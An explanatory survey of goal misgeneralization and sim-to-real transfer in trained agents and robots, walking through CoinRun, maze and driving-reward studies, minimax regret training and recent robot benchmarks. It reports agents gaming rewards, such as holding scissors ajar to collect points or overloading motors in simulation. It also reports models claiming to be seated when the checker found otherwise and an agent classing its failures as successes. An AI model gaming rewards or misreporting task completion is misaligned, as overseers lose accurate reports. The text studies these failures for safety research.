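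The researchers disabled the left hind leg of a real four-legged robot but left the simulated one intact. With DARS, the robot learned to balance after one hour of real-world practice and to move forwards and backwards after three. With ordinary fine-tuning of a simulator-trained policy, it took four hours to learn to balance and had not learned to move after six. Unlike the disabled ant, which retrained on an unaltered reward, this robot learned mostly in simulation, on a reward already adjusted for the damage.

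Whether DARS keeps the objective depends on how the environments differ. Consider the door that jams 50% of the time in the simulator and 10% of the time in reality. Under the correct reward, pushing is worth 1 point in the simulator and leaving the food outside is worth 0.5. With β = 1, the average penalty for pushing is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

Pushing is now worth 0.49 points, so the robot leaves the food outside. The real door works better than the simulated one, but the penalty applies to any difference, including an improvement. Liu, Shen and colleagues set β to 10 in their experiments, and at that value pushing would be worth about −4.1. Their guarantee is strong only when the best policy for the real world behaves almost the same way in the simulator, which a policy of pushing this door does not. They also assume that anything possible on the real robot is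 possible in the simulator.

The altered reward should not be used outside the simulator either. At the real door, the same formula averages 0.9 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.37, and subtracting a negative number adds points, so the penalty for unfamiliar physics becomes a bonus. Engineers who continue training on the real robot should therefore return to the original reward and judge the result by it. The experiment with the four-legged robot does not test whether an intended objective would survive this process, because the designers had not given the robot one.

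## Which goals do game-trained agents pursue when the game changes?

Inferring a policy's goal from its behaviour is hard on a real pavement, where there is no true score to compare the behaviour with. A game still has a true score after researchers change its layout, so they can see whether an agent that stops scoring has lost its skills or is using them to pursue another goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

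CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent saw only the screen. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level. The obstacles varied from level to level, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

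The researchers then put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent also kept dodging monsters and obstacles, but ran out of time at the end of the level with a score of zero.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it when it happens to lie on the agent's route. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by treating the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than that estimate implied, so it was not completely indifferent to coins.

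When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, and doing so in more levels strengthened the effect. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also looked for the agent's goal in its *critic*, a second network that estimates future return and guides the policy's learning. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the end wall. But in levels where the agent could walk through the end wall, it kept going right and passed through all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave its highest estimates just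 before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, not to reach the wall. A robotics team that used the critic from simulation to identify its robot's goal could therefore get the goal wrong.

### Corners, colours and keys

In another game from Langosco and colleagues, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. So a little variety in training is not always enough, though it was in CoinRun.

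In a second maze test, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so its position was not a clue. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Whether this is the wrong goal depends on what the designers wanted. The reward was correct in every training maze, but nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

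In the third game, the agent opens chests, and each chest uses up a key. Only chests earn points. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent pursued keys for their own sake, going out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

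Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for such failures. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that work in new levels, and some proxy must correlate with the goal in training but not afterwards. They expect agents to prefer proxies that are easier to learn or that provide more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests. These conditions are too common to predict which agents will fail, but they explain why training across many simulators can leave the problem in place. The 100,000 CoinRun levels gave the agent robust skills, but the coin's location did not vary between them.

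### Changes in time, company and supply

Shah and colleagues give examples of other kinds of change. In one, an agent on a grid earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, which destroys the monster. The researchers trained one agent in games of 25 steps and another in games of 100 steps, then tested both for 200 steps. Monsters are usually still around during the first 25 steps, so shields are valuable then. In the longer test, the agent trained on short games kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, while the agent trained on longer games switched almost entirely to apples.

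The grid and its rules stayed the same between training and testing, and only the length of the game changed. Engineers make the same change when they train a robot in short simulated episodes and then leave it running all day.

In a tree-harvesting game, the agent caused the change itself. It earned points for chopping trees and kept learning throughout, with no separate test phase. Trees grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was still clumsy, trees were plentiful and chopping as fast as possible was its best strategy. As its skill improved, it cleared the grid and its reward collapsed. The agent recovered only because the trees eventually grew back. One could also call this a lack of foresight, since the agent had never experienced scarcity and may not have been able to predict it. The example still shows that continued learning does not protect an agent whose first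 mistake is irreversible.

The clearest contrast with a lost skill comes from a three-dimensional world with coloured spheres. The agent earned a reward for visiting the spheres in the right order and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then made two separate changes:

- They flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck, much like the CoinRun agent with the altered contrast. This is a capability failure.
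- They replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it skilfully from one penalty to the next and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

The agent's observations included its rewards, so in principle it could have detected that it was losing points by following the bot.

This case is unusual because nobody set out to produce it. According to *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), it turned up in earlier work on how agents learn from one another. Most of the other examples required some deliberate design. In early versions of the monster game, for instance, the agent simply ran away from the monsters, until the researchers made them faster than the agent. The examples show that an agent can competently pursue a wrong goal, but they give little evidence of how often this would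 happen without such design, and Shah and colleagues ask for research on that question.

### Why a high average score tolerates a wrong goal

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough in CoinRun, but that figure may not apply to other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when the "distinguishing" levels described earlier are rare. In these levels, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can fall short on the true goal by more than an amount C. Most mazes with the cheese outside the corner are distinguishing, while a maze with the cheese in the corner is not.

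Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share after release. Scale the returns so that they run from 0 to 1. Real training does not find the very best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 says that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these acceptable policies is perfect for the proxy after release and loses more than

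β × C

on the true goal.

The proof constructs such a policy. Suppose 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average. A mouse that always runs to the corner does as well as possible in the other 99% of mazes and loses at most 1 point in each of the rest. Its average is therefore at most 0.01 below the best, which is close enough for training to stop. If 90% of mazes after release are distinguishing with C = 0.5, the mouse loses more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows that training could produce this mouse, but whether it does depends on which goals are easy for the network to learn.

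The proposed remedy is *minimax regret* training. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between its return and the best possible return. An adversary chooses the mix of levels that maximizes the policy's average regret, and the policy learns to minimize it. If the mouse always ran to the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the mouse would have to learn to look for the cheese.

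Theorem 2 turns this into a guarantee:

1. A policy that can see the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
2. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the policy's average regret is at most ε on any mix of levels.
3. The mix after release is one of those, so the policy loses at most ε there, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training.

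Using regret rather than the raw score is essential. An adversary that minimized the score would choose mazes in which walls enclose the cheese, where every policy scores zero and the agent would learn nothing. Regret in such a maze is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on the lowest score instead, the agents did not become competent in any level.

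The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything that matters, as is normal for a robot. On dry ground, the ice robot loses 1.0 metre per second if it chooses its slow policy B over its fast policy A, and on ice it loses 0.5 if it chooses A over B. If it cannot tell the surfaces apart, it minimises its worst-case regret by choosing A two times out of three, which gives an average regret of a third of a metre per second on either surface. A robot that then works only on ice loses that third, although it would have lost nothing by always using B. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this gap to their bound.

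They also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. If engineers trained the gripper-equipped cleaning robot on its flawed R̂, the adversary would look for rooms where the robot failed to hide the dirt.

### What happened when they tried it

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid games modelled on Langosco and colleagues' maze and keys-and-chests games. The cheese was usually in a corner in one game and on a dish in another, where the proxy was to go to the dish. They varied the share of levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, testing zero and values between one in 100,000 and one in ten.

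The baseline was domain randomization over a fixed mix of levels. The regret-based methods stored the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and returned to them often. The more advanced of these methods, ACCEL, also made altered copies of the stored levels.

In the corner game and in keys and chests, agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, 1% was enough for them to pursue the intended goal. All the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese in the corner game at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. Given the exact regret for each level, ACCEL produced agents that pursued the intended goal at every share above zero tested, in all three games. The agents that failed were still competent, doing well in ordinary levels and scoring well on the proxy in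 the changed ones.

The thresholds depend on design choices as well as the methods. In the dish game, for example, the agent's input encoded the dish six times and the cheese once, because the researchers wanted a clear case of an agent pursuing the proxy over the intended goal. Domain randomization might have needed a smaller share if the dish had been less prominent.

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in each level. The researchers computed this by solving the mazes with a search algorithm, which a robotics team could rarely do. The practical substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved in the level minus its current average return. This estimate worked badly in keys and chests. The agent seldom got a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate missed much of the regret there, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

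Despite the theorem, rare levels were also a problem in practice, because the adversary cannot return to a level it has never encountered. The main version of ACCEL could copy distinguishing levels but could not turn an ordinary level into one. A version that could move the cheese anywhere worked even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. Mapping performance by the position of the cheese also revealed blind spots where an otherwise successful agent failed. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train.

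### From chosen changes to physical ones

In most of these experiments, researchers chose a change because it would separate the goal from a proxy. For example, they moved the coin but didn't change gravity. The differences between a simulator and a real site, such as a motor's hidden filter or a wet floor, aren't chosen for this purpose, and many of them don't separate the goal from the proxy. A robot mouse that has learned to run to the corner will still run toward the cheese on a slippery floor if the cheese is in the corner. It may arrive late or not at all because of a gap in its capability.

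How often robots change goals depends on how many coincidences in the simulator fail to hold at the real site, so neither the 89% figure for the yellow gem nor the agents' behaviour in CoinRun is an estimate of that rate. For this problem, differences in layout and routine are probably more dangerous than differences in friction. A delivery robot that has learned to drive to the end of the row has the same problem as the CoinRun agent, and randomizing its mass, motors and camera will not help.

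In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of training levels helped agents learn to pursue it, which a large variety of obstacles had not done. A team can apply this by listing what every simulated success has in common, such as where the door is, who else is present and how long the episode lasts, and then changing each of these in some training runs. Regret-based training automates part of the search for useful variations, but only among situations the simulator can produce. For a robot whose simulator cannot produce the relevant situations, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, including letting the agent ask an expert.

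### Current models in simulated homes

The agents in these games had to work out their goal from a reward. Vision-language models that control robots receive their goal as a written instruction, which rules out some of these mistakes, but they can still act competently on the wrong target.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, gave ten models 1,000 test cases, in work dating from October 2026. In the interactive tasks, the model chose the actions, and a separate program checked the final state of the simulated world, whatever the model said about it. The planning tasks covered household chores, navigation and science procedures, and the manipulation tasks required control of a robot arm. These are the success rates for six of the models, with one attempt per task:

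| Model | Planning (157 tasks) | Manipulation (182 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Fable | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-27B | 19.1% | 11.0% |

One household task was to clean a bar of soap and put it in the bath. DeepSeek's model washed the soap and placed it in an object that the simulator calls "Bathtub". Every action was valid, but the task required "BathtubBasin", the hollow part, so the attempt met only one of three conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then picked the soap up again, put it in the basin and met all three.

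This only loosely resembles goal misgeneralization, because the models did not learn the wrong target from a reward in that simulator, and Gemini's quick correction suggests that it had misread a label. The success test may also be stricter than the intended objective. A person who asked for soap in the bath might not care which of the two objects the simulator recorded, as long as they could reach the soap.

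All ten models failed a set of eight tasks in which a simulated body had to sit down. Astra came within 20 centimetres of the seat and issued the command to sit in five of the tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven. On one couch, both Gemini 4 Argon and the DeepSeek model declared themselves seated and stopped, but the checker found that they were not. The record does not show whether the models pursued the wrong end state, such as issuing the command instead of being seated, or pursued the right one and misjudged their position. The checker did not report which condition they had missed.

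Many of the other failures look like missing skill. In 100 attempts at sequences of five manipulation goals, the model's code produced errors in 65. The model later wrote code that ran in 62 of those attempts, but only three of the 62 completed the sequence. In a separate task, DeepSeek's model brought the gripper to within 2.8 millimetres of its target above a ball, but the gripper was not holding the ball at any of four later checks. A better position estimate would not have helped, because the model needed to secure the grasp.

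Huang and colleagues could tell these cases apart because the simulator recorded whether the ball was in the gripper and whether the body was on the couch. On a physical robot, the model's own output may be the only indication that the task is finished, unless engineers add sensors or have a person check the result.

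## When simulation-trained robots fail on hardware, is the goal or the skill at fault?

Most studies of sim-to-real transfer report one success rate in the simulator and another on the robot. If a delivery robot reaches the door on 90% of simulated trips and 60% of real ones, the 30-point drop could come from a goal gap, a capability gap or both. The robot may have learned to drive to the end of the row rather than to the door, or it may be sliding on wet leaves. Separating the two gaps requires a further comparison, such as training two policies on the same reward or giving one policy a corrected goal. Several studies include such a comparison, though usually for another purpose.

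### Skills that fit only one simulator

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained legged robots to walk to a given point in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera. They kept the reward the same and varied how much physics the simulator modelled. The detailed version calculated joint torques and foot contacts 240 times a second. The simple version moved the robot's body straight to wherever its commanded velocity would take it, unless an obstacle blocked the path.

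The policies trained on detailed physics fitted the quirks of their own simulator. On a small robot called the A1, one succeeded in 49.8% of episodes in the simulator where it trained, but in only 22.3% in another simulator that used the same physics engine. Policies trained on simple physics did better overall, even when the researchers tested them with detailed physics.

The team then ran the policies on a real Spot robot in a furnished lobby, with 15 trips for each kind of training. Policies trained on detailed physics reached the goal on 40% of trips when trained in one simulator and about 67% when trained in the other. Those trained on simple physics always reached it. Among policies from the simulator that allows a direct comparison, those trained on detailed physics brought the robot within 20 centimetres of an obstacle 41.2 times per trip, compared with 3.1 times for those trained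 on simple physics. The robot also moved more slowly after detailed training, probably because the simulated robot was unstable at speeds the real one could handle.

One policy trained on this reward succeeded on every trip, so the reward is unlikely to have caused the other policies' failures. The simple-physics policy serves much like the control in the retraining test and suggests that the shortfall was almost entirely a capability gap. Crawling along and getting stuck beside a sofa also doesn't look like skilful pursuit of another goal.

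Overfitting was only part of the problem, because the simple simulator also ran much faster, which let its policies learn from about ten times as many simulation steps. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed on the real robot. The result also depends on Spot's built-in controller, which turns velocity commands into leg movements. Truong and colleagues accept that learning to walk, or to handle objects with fingers, still requires detailed physics.

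### Practising on a copy of the test

A simulator can include a copy of the test itself and still prepare a robot badly. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, compared two ways to give a robot arm extra practice. The first was a conventional simulator, SIMPLER, with digital copies of the four real test tasks. The second was a *world model*, a network trained on robot videos that predicts what the camera will show after each action. Practice in the world model did not include the test tasks. These are the success rates on the real arm, over 50 trials per task:

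| Task | Before practice | After practice in SIMPLER | After practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the aubergine in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the aubergine in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Sharma and colleagues describe the transfer from SIMPLER as poor, although practice there improved performance on three of the four tasks. The comparison can't show whether the goal or the skill was at fault, because the two kinds of practice used different rewards. In the world model, a vision-language model classified each predicted video as a success or a failure. In SIMPLER, the starting policy completed so few tasks that it would have learned almost nothing from success-or-failure rewards, so the researchers added up partial rewards for each step instead. A robot might collect these for approaching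 the aubergine without ever learning to put it in the sink.

Scoring the failed real-world attempts with the partial rewards would help distinguish between the explanations. High scores would suggest a fault in the reward, while low scores would suggest that the goal was reasonable but the arm couldn't achieve it.

### Rewards written for the simulator

Engineers often choose a simulation reward for the behaviour it produces, not because it describes what they want. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, build this into their definition of the problem. They write F for the true objective, R for the reward and 𝒯 for the range of physics used in training, and look for

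maximize over R and 𝒯: F(policy trained on R and 𝒯), measured on the real robot

R can therefore be anything that trains a good policy. In DrEureka, a language model, GPT-4, chooses both R and 𝒯, one after the other:

1. *Reward.* GPT-4 writes several reward functions as computer code. Its instructions ask for safe, smooth movement as well as success at the task. The system trains a policy on each reward, scores the policies in simulation and returns the results to GPT-4, which writes improved versions.
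2. *Tolerance.* The system takes the best policy and changes one physical setting at a time, such as friction, to find the range over which the policy still works.
3. *Randomization.* GPT-4 picks which settings to vary and by how much, within those ranges. The system then trains new policies on the same reward.

For a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second, GPT-4 multiplied five terms, covering speed, body height, uprightness, joint limits and smoothness. With speed v in metres per second and height h in metres, the first two are

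speed term = exp(−|v − 2|)

height term = exp(−5 × |h − 0.34|)

Running half a metre per second too slowly multiplies the reward by 0.61, and so does carrying the body 10 centimetres too low. Few people who want a robot to run would care that much about its height. The height term is useful because a steady body is more likely to stay upright on real hardware. On a robot with longer legs, the same term would penalize a normal stance.

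A second task shows how the simulator's faults can shape the objective. A robot hand had to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. The simulator sometimes reported absurdly fast rotation, so the score for comparing candidate rewards gave no extra credit for speeds above 0.25 radians per second, which is 5 radians in 20 seconds. The best policy turned the real cube 9.39 radians on average, but the capped score would not have ranked it above a policy that turned the cube at a steady 0.25 radians per second.

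The running experiment also varied the reward and the physics separately. These are average speeds on the real robot:

| Reward | Physics varied in training | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Ranges chosen by people | 1.32 |
| Written by GPT-4 without safety instructions | None | 0.00 |
| Written by GPT-4 with safety instructions | None | 1.21 |
| The same | Ranges chosen by people | 1.35 |
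| The same | Ranges chosen by GPT-4 without the tolerance test | 0.09 |
| The same | Ranges chosen by GPT-4 after the tolerance test | 1.66 |

The policies in the last four rows were trained with the same reward, but their speeds range from 0.09 to 1.66. The speeds differ because the policies learned to cope with different things, so the difference is one of skill. Without the tolerance test, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily that the researchers recorded their speed as zero, and many triggered the robot's motor protection.

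The second and third rows differ in the reward, but the better result after changing it doesn't prove that the old reward stood for the wrong thing. Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overloading its motors or moving unnaturally. If that is why the robot didn't move, a fresh policy trained on the real robot with the same reward might have discarded those movements as useless and learned to walk. The goal gap would then be small, and the safety terms would have fixed a capability gap by steering training away from movements that work only in the simulator. Retraining on hardware would settle the question, but it could burn out the motors that the safety terms are there to protect.

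### Testing the reward on recorded attempts

An easier test is to let people operate the robot and then check whether the reward distinguishes their successes from their failures. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to rewards written by a language model.

In one simulated task, a robot hand had to open a pair of scissors, and the reward included a term for how far open they were. The agent held them slightly open and collected points indefinitely without completing the task. Across 20 simulated hand tasks, agents exploited 10.4% of the rewards from Eureka, the method that DrEureka extends, and 4.7% of those from a newer method. Rewards more often failed because they gave too little guidance. Agents learned almost nothing from 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of the newer method's.

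The remedy is to find out which reward terms affect success. The researchers trained policies with many weightings of terms such as distance, speed and contact force, and recorded how well each policy did. From these results and the recorded movements, they estimated a graph of which quantities influence success. For a new task, the language model receives the graph and must give zero weight to any term that has no path to success. On six new simulated tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 85% of the time on average. When the language model instead guessed the graph from the task description, the average was 9%.

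The graph comes from simulated practice, so it could be wrong about real scissors. To check, the team recorded people operating a real two-armed robot by remote control in three tasks: picking up a cube, lifting a pot and opening scissors. Each task had 25 successes and 25 failures. The team then calculated the average reward per moment in each recording, without training a policy.

They summarized the results with the *AUC*, or area under the curve, which here equals the share of success-failure pairs in which the success gets the higher score. Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs, only 0.4 and 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. Only the order of the scores matters, so rewards on different scales can be compared.

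| Reward | Pick up a cube | Lift a pot | Open scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62.5% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Language model with the graph | 99.6% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% |

This design largely isolates the reward from the skill. The people supply the skill, so a slow motor or a badly trained policy can't lower the score. The language model's own rewards did little better than chance, so they would have been poor guides on this robot however well it moved.

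A high AUC is weaker evidence, because the human operators had no reason to look for loopholes in the reward. As with the feeding reward, a reward can rank existing clips well and still train a policy to do the wrong thing. The 625 pairs per task also come from only 50 recordings, so the sample is smaller than it looks. A single failure with a very high score can cause 25 pairs to be ranked in the wrong order, so two unusual recordings could account for all the errors in the scissors task.

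### Correcting the goal halfway through

A long task has a series of smaller goals, and a robot can fail by pursuing one at the wrong time. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI model to write a separate reward for each step of a task. A second model checks camera images for whether the current step is complete. If its output is yes, the system switches to the next reward and gives the policy the new step number.

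The researchers rebuilt four real scenes in simulation, trained a policy for each and ran the policies on a real arm. The tasks included closing a laptop and putting a pen in a cup. Success averaged 36.8% in the rebuilt scenes and 25.0% in the real ones. Policies that didn't receive the step number averaged 25.3% in the rebuilt scenes and 16.7% in the real ones. The researchers attribute the drop to errors in perception, calibration and physics, but they didn't measure how much each contributed.

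The checking model could also be at fault. It keeps running on the real robot, and if it wrongly indicates that the gripper holds the pen, the policy may carry an empty gripper to the cup. In simulation, the team deliberately added errors to the checker's output during policy training. When the checker marked 30% of unfinished steps as finished, the success rate fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. When it marked 30% of finished steps as unfinished, the rate fell only to 66.0%, because the robot could try again.

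Another simulated test separates the goal from the skill more directly. The researchers disturbed the scene to undo a step the robot had finished. When the step number stayed the same, the robot recovered in 1.5% of trials. When the checker could move the number back, the robot recovered in 76.0%, almost the same as the 76.5% when the simulator supplied the correct number. The policy was the same in all three cases, so in most trials the robot had the skill to recover and lacked only the right subgoal.

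Zhang and colleagues did not repeat this on the real arm, but it would be easy. A person could watch each trial and enter the correct step number. Any rise in the success rate above 25.0% would show how much the checker's mistakes had lowered it, and the remaining failures would mostly be failures of skill.

### The wrong cup or a clumsy grip

Some hardware studies sort failures by which object the robot was trying to handle. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026), the robot has to pick out a person's own cup from similar-looking ones. The system compares the scene with about five photographs of the cup, tints the matching object in the camera image and changes "my cup" in the instruction to, for example, "the red cup". The policy that moves the arm stays the same.

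The researchers divided failures into those where the system marked the wrong object, or different objects in different camera views, and those where it marked the right one but the arm failed. They give these as shares of failed trials. Multiplying by the failure rate gives shares of all trials, shown in the last two columns:

| Setting | Failed trials | Failures from marking the object | Failures from control | Marking failures, all trials | Control failures, all trials |
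|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Google robot, one camera | 37.6% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 4.9% | 32.7% |
| Simulated WidowX arm, one camera | 16.6% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 13.0% |
| Simulated Franka arm, three cameras | 38.4% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 22.7% | 15.7% |
| Real SO-101 arm, three cameras | 31.9% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 16.2% | 15.7% |

The number of cameras, rather than the move to the real world, may explain why the real arm had much more trouble finding the right object than the robots in the first two rows. The system handles each view separately, so when something partly hides the cup, one camera may track the right cup while another tracks a lookalike. The simulated arm with three cameras (third row) had even more of these failures than the real one, although the robots and tasks also differed.

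The study also counts how often the robot moved the right object. When the simulated Google robot had to pick up a particular pen holder, the original policy moved the right one in 10.5% of trials and completed the task in 8.5%. With the tinted image, it moved the right one in 89.2% and completed the task in 60.3%. Most of the original failures therefore involved the target, while many of the failures with the tinted image happened after the robot had found it. The measure includes accidental nudges, so it may overstate how often the robot found the right object.

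Choosing the right object is only part of a goal. A robot can pick the right cup and still pour coffee on the carpet, bring the cup to the wrong person or knock over others on the way. A robot that picks the wrong cup may have the right goal but be unable to tell the cups apart, or it may choose the nearest cup even when it can tell them apart. Lee and colleagues don't test which of these explains a wrong choice, so their split shows where in the system the fault lies but not what the robot's goal was.

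### Goals given in words

Some robots take their goal from an instruction and need no simulation reward. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) connected a general AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, to a robot arm through software called AMP1. The model processes camera images, writes and runs code, moves the arm and uses each result to choose its next step. It had no demonstrations of the tasks and no practice on them.

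AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials across 12 tasks. Two policies trained on robot data, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, succeeded in 49 and 30. AMP1 could clear errors in the arm's controller and continue, while such errors ended the trial for the other two. Without that advantage, AMP1 still succeeded in 94. It was slow, averaging 280 seconds per successful trial, with about three-quarters of that time spent reasoning.

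All four of AMP1's failures look like failures of skill. In two, cubes missed the plate during pouring, and in the other two, a bowl rolled off the table. The other two policies often grasped the wrong object. Both sometimes picked up the hammer when told to put every other tool in a bin. The cause may be a misunderstood instruction or a habit of grasping whatever is there, but more precise motor control wouldn't have fixed the error.

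Some of AMP1's apparent failures in simulation came from flaws in the tests. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as its model, AMP1 failed 173 of 1,200 trials on one benchmark. In 44 of those failures, the automatic checker rejected a result that satisfied the instruction, and in another 77 the object was too large, heavy or awkward for a normal grasp. On a different benchmark, AMP1 had classified nearly all of its failures in one group of tasks as successes. The instructions left out details such as which side of a stove counted as the front, and people who reviewed these attempts found AMP1's interpretation reasonable.

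A system whose policy was trained on demonstrations accepted by that checker scored slightly higher, at 96.5% compared with 95.2%. Bagherieh and colleagues argue that the policy had learned the checker's interpretation from the demonstrations. On a real stove, a robot trained this way could put a pan on what its owner considers the wrong side.

AMP1 can also acquire such habits when it practises. In one experiment, the researchers let it keep notes and code between attempts and told it only whether the simulator had accepted each result. Its success rate on new arrangements of 42 two-armed tasks rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. In a task based on the game mahjong, it learned that a tile had to stand the right way up, which the instruction hadn't mentioned. Most players would want that too, but the agent would learn an arbitrary rule of the checker in the same way, and could then follow it on a real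 robot.

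## Does a driving objective mean the same on the road as in the simulator?

Nobody has a test for good driving comparable to a program that checks whether a mahjong tile stands the right way up. A car should arrive promptly without hitting anything, give its passengers a smooth ride and leave room for other people, and these aims conflict. Waiting at a junction for a generous gap is safe and polite, but it delays the passengers and everyone behind the car. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) add fuel, wear, pollution and the law to these aims. They also point out that driving culture varies by region, so the right balance in one city may be wrong in another.

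Even progress is hard to score. If the reward is proportional to the share of the route covered, a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway gets the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, even though Knox and colleagues would rather use the second.

Other drivers also react to the car, so whether it can safely push into a gap depends on whether the driver behind brakes. In a simulator, that depends on the traffic model. If simulated drivers always brake, pushing in never causes a crash, and a reward with far too small a collision penalty can train the same policy as a correct one. Recordings of real traffic show only one outcome per drive, not what a different action would have led to, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out. That study therefore uses CARLA, a widely used driving simulator,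 to rerun the same scene with a different action. But the other vehicle follows a fixed script in every run, so the reruns don't show how a driver would respond.

### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

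1. *Unsafe shaping.* The reward pays for a style of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of for results.
2. *Preference order.* It ranks two trips the opposite way from people.
3. *Risk tolerance.* It makes driving worthwhile at a crash rate that people would not accept.
4. *Loopholes.* The trained car can earn points by doing something nobody wants, such as circling to collect points for progress.
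5. *Missing results.* It leaves out something people care about, such as the passengers' comfort.
6. *Double counting.* Two terms measure the same thing, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both include damage to the car.
7. *Trial and error.* The designers adjusted the reward until their agent drove well.
8. *Incomplete description.* The publication omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor or what ends a trip.

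Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly included shaping. One penalized every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Potential shaping would pass the first check because it leaves the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards studied in detail came with that guarantee.

The seventh check, for trial-and-error reward design, matters most for transfer. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. A reward tuned this way suits the simulator, algorithm and training time the designers used, and its effects elsewhere are unknown.

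### How many crashes is a trip worth?

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher score. These are four of the nine, with the researchers' estimates of the undiscounted return:

| Reward designed for | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
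|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving in CARLA, from the paper that introduced the simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving round a roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Driving in CARLA after imitating people | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |

Only the intersection reward in this table has the right order. It subtracts 0.01 points for every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. The third check asks how much risk it tolerates. Let p be the share of safe crossings at which driving and staying parked have the same average score:

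0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

The solution is p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which means roughly five safe crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long and the crash happens halfway, so the car covers

(0.835/0.165 + 0.5) × 0.02 km ≈ 0.11 km per crash

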